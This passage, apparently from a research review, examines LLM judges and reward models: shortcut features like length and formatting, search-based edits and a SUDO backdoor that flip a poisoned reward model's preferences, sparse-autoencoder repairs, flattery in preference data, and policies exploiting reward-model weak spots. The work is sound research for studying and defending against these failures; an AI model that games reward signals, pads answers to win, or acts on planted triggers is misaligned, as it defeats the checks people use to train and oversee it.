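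Always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this test set, so the probe might only have learned to prefer short answers. To check this, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and position, and retrained the probe. It still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. The activations therefore contained information about which answer people preferred that was missing from the verdicts.

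Across eight benchmarks, the order-averaged verdicts scored 62.5% on average and the probe scored 72.1%. The probe's gain was largest where length alone predicted the human label. On HH-RLHF, the dataset in which Wu reversed labels, the probe did slightly worse than the verdicts (55.5% against 58.2%). The probe gave no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

The probe learns from human labels, so these figures show what a classifier can extract from the activations, not that the judges secretly knew the right answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram establish that the activations contain information about the preference and that changing activations changes the verdict. They leave open whether the judge used that information to decide.

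The evidence for the second claim is strong. Copying in activations from another run could change the verdict, starting about 58% of the way through the network. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that carry information between words, reduced position bias by 33–54%, while switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it by about 3%. But judges whose verdicts could be changed earlier in the network did not gain more from the probe.

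The study compares the probe with the verdict, not with a written rationale, and the probe's output is itself only a number. A person can still use it to decide which verdicts to check, because on the adversarial test set the probe's confidence predicted the judge's errors much better than the judge's own confidence did.

### Can language models grade faithfulness?

All these interventions take work, so a developer may prefer to ask a language model whether the reasoning is faithful. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested this with 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. They replaced one step in the middle of each with a plausible step that didn't follow, and measured how often three models raised an alarm:

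| Grader | Broken step | Sound step | Sound whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 40.4% |

When the graders saw a whole broken solution, they noticed a problem 88–94% of the time. The best grader at locating the broken step, o4-mini, found it in only 68.0% of cases. If one solution in ten had a broken step, about four in five of o4-mini's alarms would be false.

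The graders were worse at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle part of the solutions and asked the graders to score coverage on Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scale. The average score stayed at around 3. A capable grader may fill in gaps that a weaker reader could not.

Newer graders may do better, but C2-Faith measures only whether the steps are logical and complete, so even a perfect grader would give a perfect score to a sound derivation that the model wrote after copying the answer. Language models are more useful for interpreting the results of an intervention. In *RFEval*, o3 only had to label which option each part of an output supported, and its labels closely matched those given by people (F1 = 0.95).

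### A judge that agrees with people and fails

Gemma-2-9B shows how a judge can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Tapwal and colleagues had it compare a language model's summaries with those of TextRank, a program that copies important sentences from the text. Gemma chose the language model's summary in all 1,000 comparisons, and they think such choices often reflected real differences in quality. If people made the same choice 95% of the time, usually because the summary was more complete, Gemma would have a preference accuracy of 95%, and it would also match their reasons by writing "more complete".

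But when both summaries were paraphrases by one language model, Gemma chose summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 cases without labels and in all 1,000 with them. Adding labels therefore changed at least 460 verdicts, a flip rate of at least 46%, on pairs that people mostly considered ties. If Gemma still wrote "more complete", that reason could not explain the change. The comparison with TextRank wouldn't reveal this, because the summary's quality and a label naming the language model would both favour the same summary.

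### What the tests establish about robustness and legibility

Swapping a cue directly measures how robust the verdict is to that cue, but not to others. Reading a model's internal states can help show where a surface feature influences the verdict, but it doesn't give a reader any reasoning to check.

Tests that force a verdict or replace the reasoning matter more for legibility. A person checks a rationale to learn whether the verdict is right, and finding a mistake is much less useful if the judge would have reached the same verdict anyway. But these tests don't measure whether a person can find the mistake. None of the studies timed readers or asked them to catch bad verdicts, as Kirchner and colleagues did with mathematics solutions.

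Replacing the reasoning also brings the two goals into conflict. Suppose a judge's rationale says that 2000 − 1050 is 950, and an experimenter changes the 950 to 1400. If the verdict depends on the rationale, the judge should now choose Answer 1, but a robust judge should not be misled by a false line that anyone could have inserted. The judge can satisfy both requirements by openly rejecting the line and explaining why, so a replacement test for judges should count that as a pass.

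## Finding and removing fragile features in reward models

A scalar reward model produces no reasoning, so researchers can't test it by replacing its reasons, but they can edit the answers it scores. When an irrelevant edit flips the model's preference, they can train it to ignore edits of that kind, or look inside it for the features that the edit changed. Looking inside might make the model more robust and easier to understand.

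### How length becomes a shortcut

Suppose the correct answer is the longer one in 80% of the training pairs, and the reward model's check for errors picks the correct answer only 75% of the time, regardless of length, because a faulty subtraction is hard to spot. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when length contributes ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the gap between the scores, and the error check contributes ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. Whenever the two clues favor different answers, the model scores the longer one higher. This is the best use of the two clues on the training data, but it means any answer can win a comparison by being padded until it is the longer one. If the error check were right 90% of the time, it would contribute 2.20 and outweigh length.

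Format and tone can become shortcuts in the same way. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much different features change an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raise that chance by 19 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowers it by 14. Reddit users prefer slang, while annotators in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contested topics, prefer a neutral and formal tone.

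These are correlations, and some of the features may be worth rewarding. Headings can make an answer easier to read, and tastes differ. In another dataset, Community Alignment, most annotators prefer bullet points to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. A feature is a shortcut when the model rewards or penalizes it where it doesn't matter. Answers in Community Alignment that stress sustainability are 34 percentage points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize it even when the user asked about it.

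### Searching for a flip

In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers at ETH Zürich call a reward model unstable on a pair of answers if some edit reverses its preference without changing the meaning of the answers or which one people would prefer. They tried three kinds of edit:

- **Paraphrase.** The gradient of the score shows which five tokens in each answer affect it most, and GPT-4o rewords the answer at those points. This repeats up to 15 times, or until the preference flips.
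- **Added phrases.** The better answer gets a line such as "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading", and the worse one gets a line calling it helpful and safe. The researchers try up to five such pairs of lines.
- **Backdoor.** The word SUDO goes into the prompt. This works only on a model that someone has poisoned, and one of the four models had learned from data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned.

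They tested pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from TruthfulQA, where the model has to prefer a true answer to a false one. The flip rates below are shares of the preferences that were correct before the edit:

| Reward model | Harmlessness, paraphrase | Harmlessness, added phrases | TruthfulQA, paraphrase | TruthfulQA, added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
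| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 30.7% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

SUDO flipped 92.5% of the poisoned model's correct preferences on harmlessness and 96.9% on TruthfulQA.

These figures measure how often a search succeeds, which is a much harsher test than a single ordinary rewording. When Zhou and colleagues used fixed edits, two reward models from the same Skywork family lost only 11.4% of their correct verdicts.

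A flip on a close call is less worrying than one on a clear case. Before any edit, the Skywork models preferred the true answer on only about 28% of the TruthfulQA pairs, and Beaver-7B on 14.4%. The test therefore covers only those few pairs, and the models' preferences on them were probably weak. Many HH-RLHF pairs are also close calls, as Wu's participants agreed with the labels only slightly more often than chance.

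Some of the edits are probably relevant, too. For example, if a correct date comes with a warning that it may be misleading, a reader has some reason to trust it less. The paraphrases are a fairer test in this respect, provided GPT-4o preserved the meaning.

### Splitting what predicts the label from what doesn't

One way to repair a reward model is to train it so that irrelevant features can't reach the score. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, call their version CausalRM. The language model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, h. An encoder splits h into a "causal" part, z_c, and a "non-causal" part, z_n, and only z_c feeds the layer that produces the score. The training loss is

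L_pref + λ₁K_c + λ₂L_rec + λ₃K_n − λ₄L_adv

L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, computed from z_c. K_c and K_n are penalties that limit how much information each part carries. L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both parts together, and it keeps the encoder from discarding everything. L_adv is the loss of an adversary, a second scorer trained to predict people's preferences from z_n alone. The encoder is trained to increase this loss, so it removes from z_n whatever would help predict those preferences.

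Nothing in this loss marks length as irrelevant. If longer answers usually win, length helps predict the label, so the adversary removes it from z_n. The reconstruction term then favours keeping it in z_c, which determines the score. The method separates features that predict the labels from features that don't, so it separates quality from shortcuts only if shortcuts predict the labels poorly. Protection against shortcuts most plausibly comes from K_c, which penalises z_c for carrying clues that add little.

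The experiments fit this reading. Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut, much as Ye and colleagues had done for Con-J. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. Compared with training and testing on clean data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of preference accuracy on the familiar test sets. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information without splitting it, lost 4.0 points, and CausalRM lost 1.7. Limiting the information may therefore account for most of the protection. (Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, but the prefix is a stock phrase that doesn't agree with any opinion of the user's.)

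CausalRM's scores for preferred mathematics solutions also barely changed with length, whereas the other reward models tended to score longer solutions lower. When each reward model was used to train a policy on mathematics, CausalRM's policy answered 74.0% of the familiar test problems correctly, up from 66.9% before training, and the ordinary reward model's policy reached 67.8%. InfoRM's policy fell to 48.0%, and its predicted reward diverged widely from its actual accuracy. InfoRM had been fairly robust to the planted prefix in dialogue, so robustness to one planted edit is a poor guide to how reliable a reward model will be when a policy is optimised against it on another task.

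### Recovering the question from the answer

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead separate what the prompt asks for from everything else in an answer. They measure the first part by how well a decoder can recover the prompt from the answer. A decoder can recover a good deal about the soldiers question from the line "(2000 − 1050) ÷ 2 = 475 metres a day", but nothing from a polite closing line.

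To train the decoder, they collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each. The answers to a prompt share a request but differ in style, so the decoder should come to rely on what they share. If u is a coded version of the answer and x a numerical summary of the prompt, the misalignment score is the decoder's squared error:

s = ‖Lu + b − x‖²

Here L and b are the decoder's learned weights. The reward model then trains on the loss

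−log σ((r_chosen − r_rejected) + k(s_chosen − s_rejected))

Training fits r + ks to the labels instead of r alone. The model therefore learns roughly the ordinary reward minus ks, which lowers the score of an answer that contains little information about its prompt.

An answer of 700 metres fits the soldiers question as well as one of 475 metres, so this score can't detect the arithmetic error. The decoder favoured original answers over longer or more flattering rewrites 87.7% of the time, but it distinguished preferred from rejected answers only 48.7% of the time, about as well as guessing. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the score may favour relevant but false answers, and they rely on the human labels for correctness.

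Within those limits, the method helped. The weighted accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. In a test with long and short versions of the same answer, the ordinary reward model favoured one length in about three-quarters of the pairs, while the new one split almost evenly. Given two long answers, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted, the ordinary model chose the on-topic answer half the time and the new model chose it 64.2% of the time. But when the new model picked the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the unadjusted rate didn't change.

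Accuracy on safety questions fell by 1.5 points for the larger model and 4.2 points for a smaller one. The method tends to penalise refusals because they don't give what the prompt literally asks for. Lu and colleagues limited this effect by switching the adjustment off for extreme cases.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model represents each token of text internally as a list of thousands of numbers. A concept such as politeness is usually spread over many of these numbers, and each number takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries, or features, from a much larger dictionary. For a list h, it computes

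z = max(0, Wh + b) and ĥ = Vz + c

where z gives the strength of each feature and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h. The matrices W and V and the offsets b and c come from training, which minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term preserves information, and the second pushes most features to zero. Ideally, each remaining feature corresponds to something a person could name, such as a closing line that offers more help, but training doesn't guarantee this. Somebody has to read the texts that activate a feature to find out what it means.

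The ETH researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on their four reward models. They averaged each feature over the tokens of each answer and gave a small classifier the differences between the two answers' averages. For the larger Skywork model, the classifier separated flipped paraphrases from unedited pairs with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for a classifier using the model's raw activations. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so the classifier had partly learned GPT-4o's style.

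The comparison with raw activations may exaggerate the dictionary's value. The autoencoder sets each token's negative values to zero before averaging, whereas the raw activations are averaged directly, which can cancel out a brief signal. A random dictionary of the same size would show how much of the advantage comes from zeroing alone, but the study's baselines don't include one.

The researchers then tried two repairs. Feature steering finds the 200 features whose activity rises most under the edits and switches them off whenever the model scores an answer. Residual correction leaves the score alone and adds a learned adjustment:

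new score = old score + w · z + b

Here z is the answer's averaged and normalised features, and w and b are learned weights. Training pushes the adjustment to restore the right order on edited pairs and stay near zero on unedited ones.

For the larger Skywork model, the correction restored 81.3% of the harmlessness preferences that the added phrases had flipped and kept 96.1% of the correct preferences on unedited pairs. With new phrases that shared no vocabulary with the old ones, it still restored 68.7%. It restored only 20.5% of the preferences flipped by paraphrases. Steering restored 29.5% of those, but it cut the smaller Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to about 60%.

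### Reading what the labels reward

Movva and colleagues apply a sparse autoencoder to the dataset instead of the reward model. They turn each answer in a pair into a numerical summary of its text, subtract one summary from the other, and train the autoencoder on the differences. It learns only 32 features, with about four active in each pair. A language model describes what distinguishes the answers in five pairs that strongly activate a feature. A second model uses the description to label new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if those labels match its activity. They then use a regression to find which of the remaining features predict people's choices.

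The features capture a good part of what shapes people's preferences. They predicted preferences with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a black-box reward model and 0.5 for guessing. Some annotators also explained their choices in writing. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

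On Chatbot Arena, the strongest feature was refusal, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. In many of the pairs, one model had rightly refused a toxic request and the other had fulfilled it, and users overwhelmingly voted for the model that fulfilled it. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while accuracy on other subjects stayed within the margin of error.

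The paper's abstract gives this gain as 37%, meaning 37 percentage points in how often a reward model ranks the safe answer first, where guessing would score 25%. This figure doesn't measure how a policy trained against that reward model would behave, and the repaired model still got more than half the questions wrong.

Reversing these Arena labels also differs from making a model ignore padding, because it changes what the reward model is meant to prefer rather than how consistently it applies that preference. Wu reversed labels at random to imitate mistakes, but the Arena labels probably recorded what users wanted, so reversing them overrules those users. A developer can reasonably do that with toxic requests.

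### Predicting what training will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether features in preference data predict what a policy learns from it. Using Dolci, an open preference dataset, they measured how much more often each group of related features appeared in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They then trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on the data with DPO and measured how its answers changed. The prediction explained about 90% of the variation in these changes between groups. For behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, which were often rare, it explained 58%.

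The features suggested that training on Dolci would make the model comply with more harmful requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer of them. They also helped identify a set of examples that rewarded flattering answers to people with speculative theories of physics. A developer would be unlikely to think to check for such flattery in advance.

Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted feature. Filtering removes the examples or tokens that teach it. Steering adds the feature to the model's activations during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it. Inoculation prompting asks for the feature in the training prompts and drops the request afterwards, so that the model treats it as something to do on request. Reward shaping subtracts a penalty:

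new reward = old reward − λ × strength of the feature

With the sign reversed, it can also encourage a feature such as refusing harmful requests. On four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

Other features were harder to isolate. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted a single formatting habit, such as bold text, the model usually changed its use of tables and emojis too. Features from sparse autoencoders were more selective but removed less of the habit. Of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, only inventing links to sensitive resources fell by a statistically reliable amount. The physics flattery did not fall reliably, perhaps because the model was already sycophantic before this training and the dataset contained few other examples.

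### Reward models with named inputs

A developer can also choose readable features in advance. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) give a reward model four extra inputs: the answer's length, a toxicity score, whether it is a refusal, and how similar it is to the prompt. The score is

r = w · h + φ · f + interactions between h and f

where h is the model's summary of the text and f holds the four named features. On HH-RLHF, the best score for ranking people's preferences rose from below 0.74 to 0.84, on the same scale where guessing scores 0.5. That is a lot for four numbers computed from text the model could already read.

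Each of these inputs has a plain meaning, but that doesn't make it a good reason to prefer an answer. Length is the best-known shortcut, and the model receives it directly. Some of the improvement could come from using length more effectively, which would make the model agree better with the labels but also make it easier to fool with padding. A test on padded answers would settle this better than a higher ranking score.

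The weights are also harder to interpret than the inputs. The text summary h also contains information about length, so the weight on the length input doesn't show length's whole effect. Oprea and Bâra found that the features had weak effects individually and mattered more in combination. A weight can also be easy to interpret but undesirable. Refusing a dangerous request helps an answer win in HH-RLHF, while Arena voters punish refusals, so the same named input could get a positive weight from one dataset and a negative weight from the other.

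### Do the repairs need anyone to look?

CausalRM made reward models more robust without anyone inspecting any features. Lu and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to encode the answers, but nobody inspects its features either. They also compared their method with a simpler one that only adds training pairs designed to break the link between surface features and the label. On RewardBench, their method scored 86.8% against the simpler method's 85.9% with the larger model, but 74.5% against 75.5% with the smaller one. The case for their more elaborate method therefore depends on its rewrite tests, which compared it only with an ordinary reward model.

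*Preference Instability in Reward Models* has the most useful controls. These are the shares of flipped harmlessness preferences that each repair restored in the poisoned model:

| Repair | Paraphrase | Added phrases | SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, 200 selected features | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.1% |
| Steering, 200 random features | 34.8% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| Correction using sparse features | 26.6% | 92.0% | 21.3% |
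| Correction using raw activations | 18.6% | 74.9% | 14.0% |

The choice of features to switch off clearly mattered for SUDO and for the added phrases, though not for paraphrases. But a program chose the features by how much their activity rose, so the repair would have worked the same way even if no one could interpret them. A correction based on raw activations, which people can't interpret, still restored three-quarters of the preferences flipped by added phrases. The results support using sparse features for repair, but they don't show that understanding the features made the model more robust.

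Reading the features mattered more in the work on preference data. An algorithm can find that Arena voters tend to vote against refusals, but a person has to decide that a reward model shouldn't learn this. After that, the repair may not need a sparse autoencoder. A developer could find 1,000 harmful pairs with an ordinary refusal classifier and reverse their labels. If that improved safety as much, the readable features would have been useful only for revealing the problem.

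Bhalla and colleagues found similar results, with one exception. They planted traits in 5% of the training data, including a habit of bringing up goblins, and then tried to stop the model from learning them. Inoculation prompting, which requires no access to the model's internals, substantially reduced the traits. However, it did not consistently help restore refusals of harmful requests, while reward shaping, which requires some way to measure the feature, did.

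### Transparency for engineers

Three machine-learning researchers judged whether Movva and colleagues' features were readable. They rated all 47 of the features that predicted preferences as interpretable, and 41 as helpful. Those ratings suggest that the features would help someone decide what to do with a dataset, but a list of what Arena voters tend to like doesn't help a user who wants to know whether an answer is right.

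The ETH researchers highlight the words in an answer that most activate the unstable features. The highlights usually landed on the added warning or on SUDO, which would help an engineer notice an attack. For paraphrases, the highlights were scattered over the text.

In the soldiers problem, an engineer might discover that a reward model favours answers with a closing summary, and switch that feature off. The model's judgements would then be more robust, and Answer 2 might still score higher however much padding was added to Answer 1. But a reader who asked why Answer 2 had won would still get only two scores, with no mention of the subtraction.

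## Experiments that would test both gains at once

If a judge's preference accuracy predicted how good a policy it would train, developers could compare judges on a benchmark and save a lot of money by skipping the training runs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this for reward models in *RewardBench 2*. On most of the benchmark's questions, a model has to pick the one correct answer out of four.

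They began with a use that involves no training. A language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated with the quality of the picked answers at 0.87. Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train that same language model by reinforcement learning. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training:

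| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones from the same family | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 66.7, 65.6 | 57.0, 58.5 |
| Three built on another model, Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9, 71.9, 69.4 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 |

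The benchmark identified the bad reward models but didn't help to choose among the decent ones. The highest-scoring reward model, at 72.9, hardly improved the policy, although it was the best of the 17 at picking from 16 answers. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but "not sufficient".

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes on the trained policies from Chatbot Arena users who didn't know which model they were reading. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement over the untrained model, which scored 1178.

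Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted them slightly better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. But with only nine policies, the correlation's 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95 by the usual approximation. Frick and colleagues also used an offline form of DPO, in which the answers come from the model before DPO training, so the policy had little chance to learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

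Later results are less encouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against 13 reward models and found correlations below 0.4, some of them negative, between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's real improvement. They measured real quality by another reward model's score, as studies in this field often do. They also show mathematically why some errors do no harm. If a reward model ranks two poor answers in the wrong order but scores both below the policy's average, training still makes both less likely. Other errors can help. Suppose the best answer should score 1, a common mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Training may settle on the mediocre answer for a very long time, but if the reward model wrongly gives that answer −1, the policy learns the best one without this delay.

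### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report that a more accurate generative judge can train a worse policy. They trained judges of creative writing in five sizes. Judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate at every size than judges that gave only a verdict, yet the verdict-only judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. A reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate also trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

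This is weak evidence that reasoning harms judges. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the verdict-only judges by imitation, so the training method could explain the difference. The "gold" evaluator that rated the policies was a verdict-only judge from the same model family, and may have shared the verdict-only judges' preferences. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge opened with the same line, which a human reader would soon find repetitive.

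Lai and colleagues found a similar gap between two judges of equal accuracy. An experiment therefore has to measure legibility and robustness directly, with people as the final reference wherever possible.

### Can a reader predict the judge?

One test of an explanation is whether it helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would have led a reader to expect the opposite answer to the second question.

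The two measures of an explanation are precision and generality. Precision is the share of changed questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer, counting only questions whose answers the reader can predict from the explanation. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions. "Humans don't eat meat" is more general than "Muslims don't eat pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions.

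Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on questions with two possible answers. Reasoning written before the answer was not much more precise than an explanation written afterwards. Precision also didn't correlate with plausibility, so Chen and colleagues warn that training models to win people's approval may not make their explanations more informative. The measure does detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers forced a model to defend an answer it had rejected.

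A precision of 80% is hard to interpret alone, because a reader might have predicted most of the answers without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore uses two predictions, one made from the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and another made after also seeing the explanation. The improvement from the first to the second measures what the explanation added. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs this kind of two-phase test with both people and language models.

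The test suits judges well. Suppose a judge's rationale for preferring Answer 2 in the soldiers problem is that Answer 1 gets 2000 − 1050 wrong. We then correct the subtraction in Answer 1, put the mistake into Answer 2, and ask a reader which answer the judge will now choose. A reader who believes the rationale will predict Answer 1. If the rationale were instead Con-J's remark that Answer 2 was a little simpler in expression, the reader would predict Answer 2 again.

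In one of the two tasks that Chen and colleagues studied, choosing between two responses, people often disagreed about what the explanations implied. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.50 for factual questions. A study of both gains also has to measure robustness separately from predictability, because a predictable judge can still be a bad one. If a judge's stated rule is to pick the longer answer and it always follows that rule, readers can predict its choices perfectly, but attackers can easily fool it.

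### Four judges for the same money

The following study is an original proposal, not one taken from the literature. It trains four judges that differ only in the reasons attached to their preference labels. Suppose that each has a budget of 1,000 hours of human work, that comparing two answers takes two minutes, and that writing down specific reasons takes another two:

| Training data | Labelled pairs |
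|---|---|
| Labels alone | 30,000 |
| Labels with human reasons | 15,000 |
| Labels with machine-written reasons | just under 30,000, after computing costs |
| Labels with human reasons from the wrong pairs | 15,000 |

All four judges start from the same language model, write reasons before their verdicts, and learn by the same algorithm, which avoids the confound in Raychev and colleagues' comparison. The untrained model is the baseline. If training on labels alone improves neither legibility nor robustness over this baseline, any gain from the other datasets is due to the reasons they contain.

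The judge trained with human reasons gets only half as many labels as the judge trained on labels alone. If it still does better, the reasons were worth the money. If it does worse, the reasons may be useless or the labels may be too few. Training another judge on 15,000 labels alone would show which explanation is right.

The same base model should write the machine reasons, to avoid the weakness in R-Align's comparison, where a stronger model wrote them.

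The wrong-pair reasons control for style. They teach the judge to write specific criticisms in an expert's voice, but the criticisms were written about other answers. Each reason should come from a pair in the same subject whose preferred answer was in the same position. Otherwise the reasons would often favour the wrong answer, and the judge would learn to contradict itself. The reward also can't multiply a score for matching reasons by a score for the verdict, as Wang and colleagues did, because a judge that ignored the irrelevant reasons would get no reward for correct verdicts. It would be better to train every judge that is given reasons to imitate them, and to reward verdicts separately.

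### Measuring legibility, faithfulness and robustness

To measure legibility, editors plant errors in rationales without knowing which judge wrote them. For the soldiers problem, they might change "2000 − 1050 is 950" to "2000 − 1050 is 1400" and adjust the later lines and the verdict to match. If a rationale contains nothing specific enough to falsify, they only reverse the verdict and swap the names of the answers. Readers then have 45 seconds to decide whether the verdict is right, as in Kirchner and colleagues' tests. Half of the rationales they see are correct and unedited, because a reader who rejects everything would catch every error. A judge is more legible only if its readers catch more errors without raising more false alarms.

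To test faithfulness, the experimenters replace part of a rationale with something false and see whether the verdict changes. They also count it as a pass if the model openly rejects the false part. Readers also take the two-phase prediction test on changed pairs.

Robustness needs three tests:

- the flip rate under edits such as padding, counted only over verdicts that were correct before the edit
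- accuracy in subjects missing from the training data
- the quality of a policy trained against each judge, as rated by people with plenty of time or by an answer key

The policy test is the most important of these and the easiest to get wrong. Because of overoptimisation, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also studies, real quality can peak and then fall during training, so a single measurement may come before or after the peak. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, a policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained by an untrained version of that judge peaked lower but was at 542 at the same step, so which judge ranks higher depends on when the policies are measured. The study should fix the points of comparison in advance, at equal KL divergence from the starting model, and report the whole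 curve.

Different people must write the reasons and test the judges. Otherwise, a judge might score well by picking up the writers' vocabulary and pet complaints. The edits must also target weaknesses that the training data didn't address. If the training data balanced long and short answers, a test with padding shows only that the developers fixed a problem they already knew about, so the test should include other edits, such as adding false claims of authority. Likewise, if the training reasons mostly concern arithmetic, some of the planted errors should be misquoted facts.

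### How many judgements the study needs

Suppose readers catch 60% of the planted errors in the rationales of the judge trained on labels alone, and we want to detect a rise to 70% with human reasons. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (80% power), the number of judgements for each judge is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

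This assumes that every judgement is independent, but a careful reader catches more errors than a careless one, so ten judgements from one person contain less information than ten from ten people. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the number of judgements needed grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, to about 671, which requires 68 people for each judge. With four judges, and a correct rationale for every faulty one, the readers spend about 68 hours in total, which is little compared with the 1,000 hours that went into each judge's training data.

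Smaller gains take far more judgements to detect. To detect a rise from 60% to 65%, each judge needs about 1,470 independent judgements, or about 2,800 with the same correlation.

Confirming both gains is harder than confirming either one. If both gains are real and the tests of legibility and robustness are independent, each with 80% power, the chance that both tests detect a gain is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 89% power for each test, which increases the legibility test from 671 judgements to about 880.

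The flip-rate test makes high joint power easier to reach because it needs no readers. With 2,000 pairs, it would almost certainly detect a fall in the flip rate from 30% to 20%, so joint power would be close to that of the legibility test alone. The policy test lacks this advantage if people do the rating.

These calculations treat each judge as fixed, but training the same judge again gives a somewhat different one. Suppose the share of errors that readers catch varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three runs for each kind of data and 671 judgements spread over them, the chance of detecting a 10-point gain falls below 50%. Fixing that requires more training runs, not more readers. Raychev and colleagues note that their own intervals leave out this variation.

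### What each explanation predicts

The two gains might share a cause, be independent, or conflict. The proposed study should give different results in each case:

| Test | Shared cause | Independence | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons instead of labels alone | Readers catch more errors and fewer verdicts flip | Either measure can improve without the other | Improving one measure worsens the other |
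| Reasons from the wrong pairs | Neither gain appears | Verdicts may become more stable, but readers catch no more errors | Readers trust the rationales more and catch fewer errors |
| Corrupting the judge's reasons | More verdicts flip under irrelevant edits | The flip rate stays the same | Persuasive false reasons change correct verdicts |
| Rewarding rationales that readers find convincing | Little change if the reasons stay correct | Readers' approval rises and the flip rate stays the same | Readers' approval rises and so does the flip rate |
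| Training a policy against the judge | People's ratings keep pace with the judge's for longer | Legibility doesn't predict when ratings diverge | The most convincing judges are the easiest to exploit |

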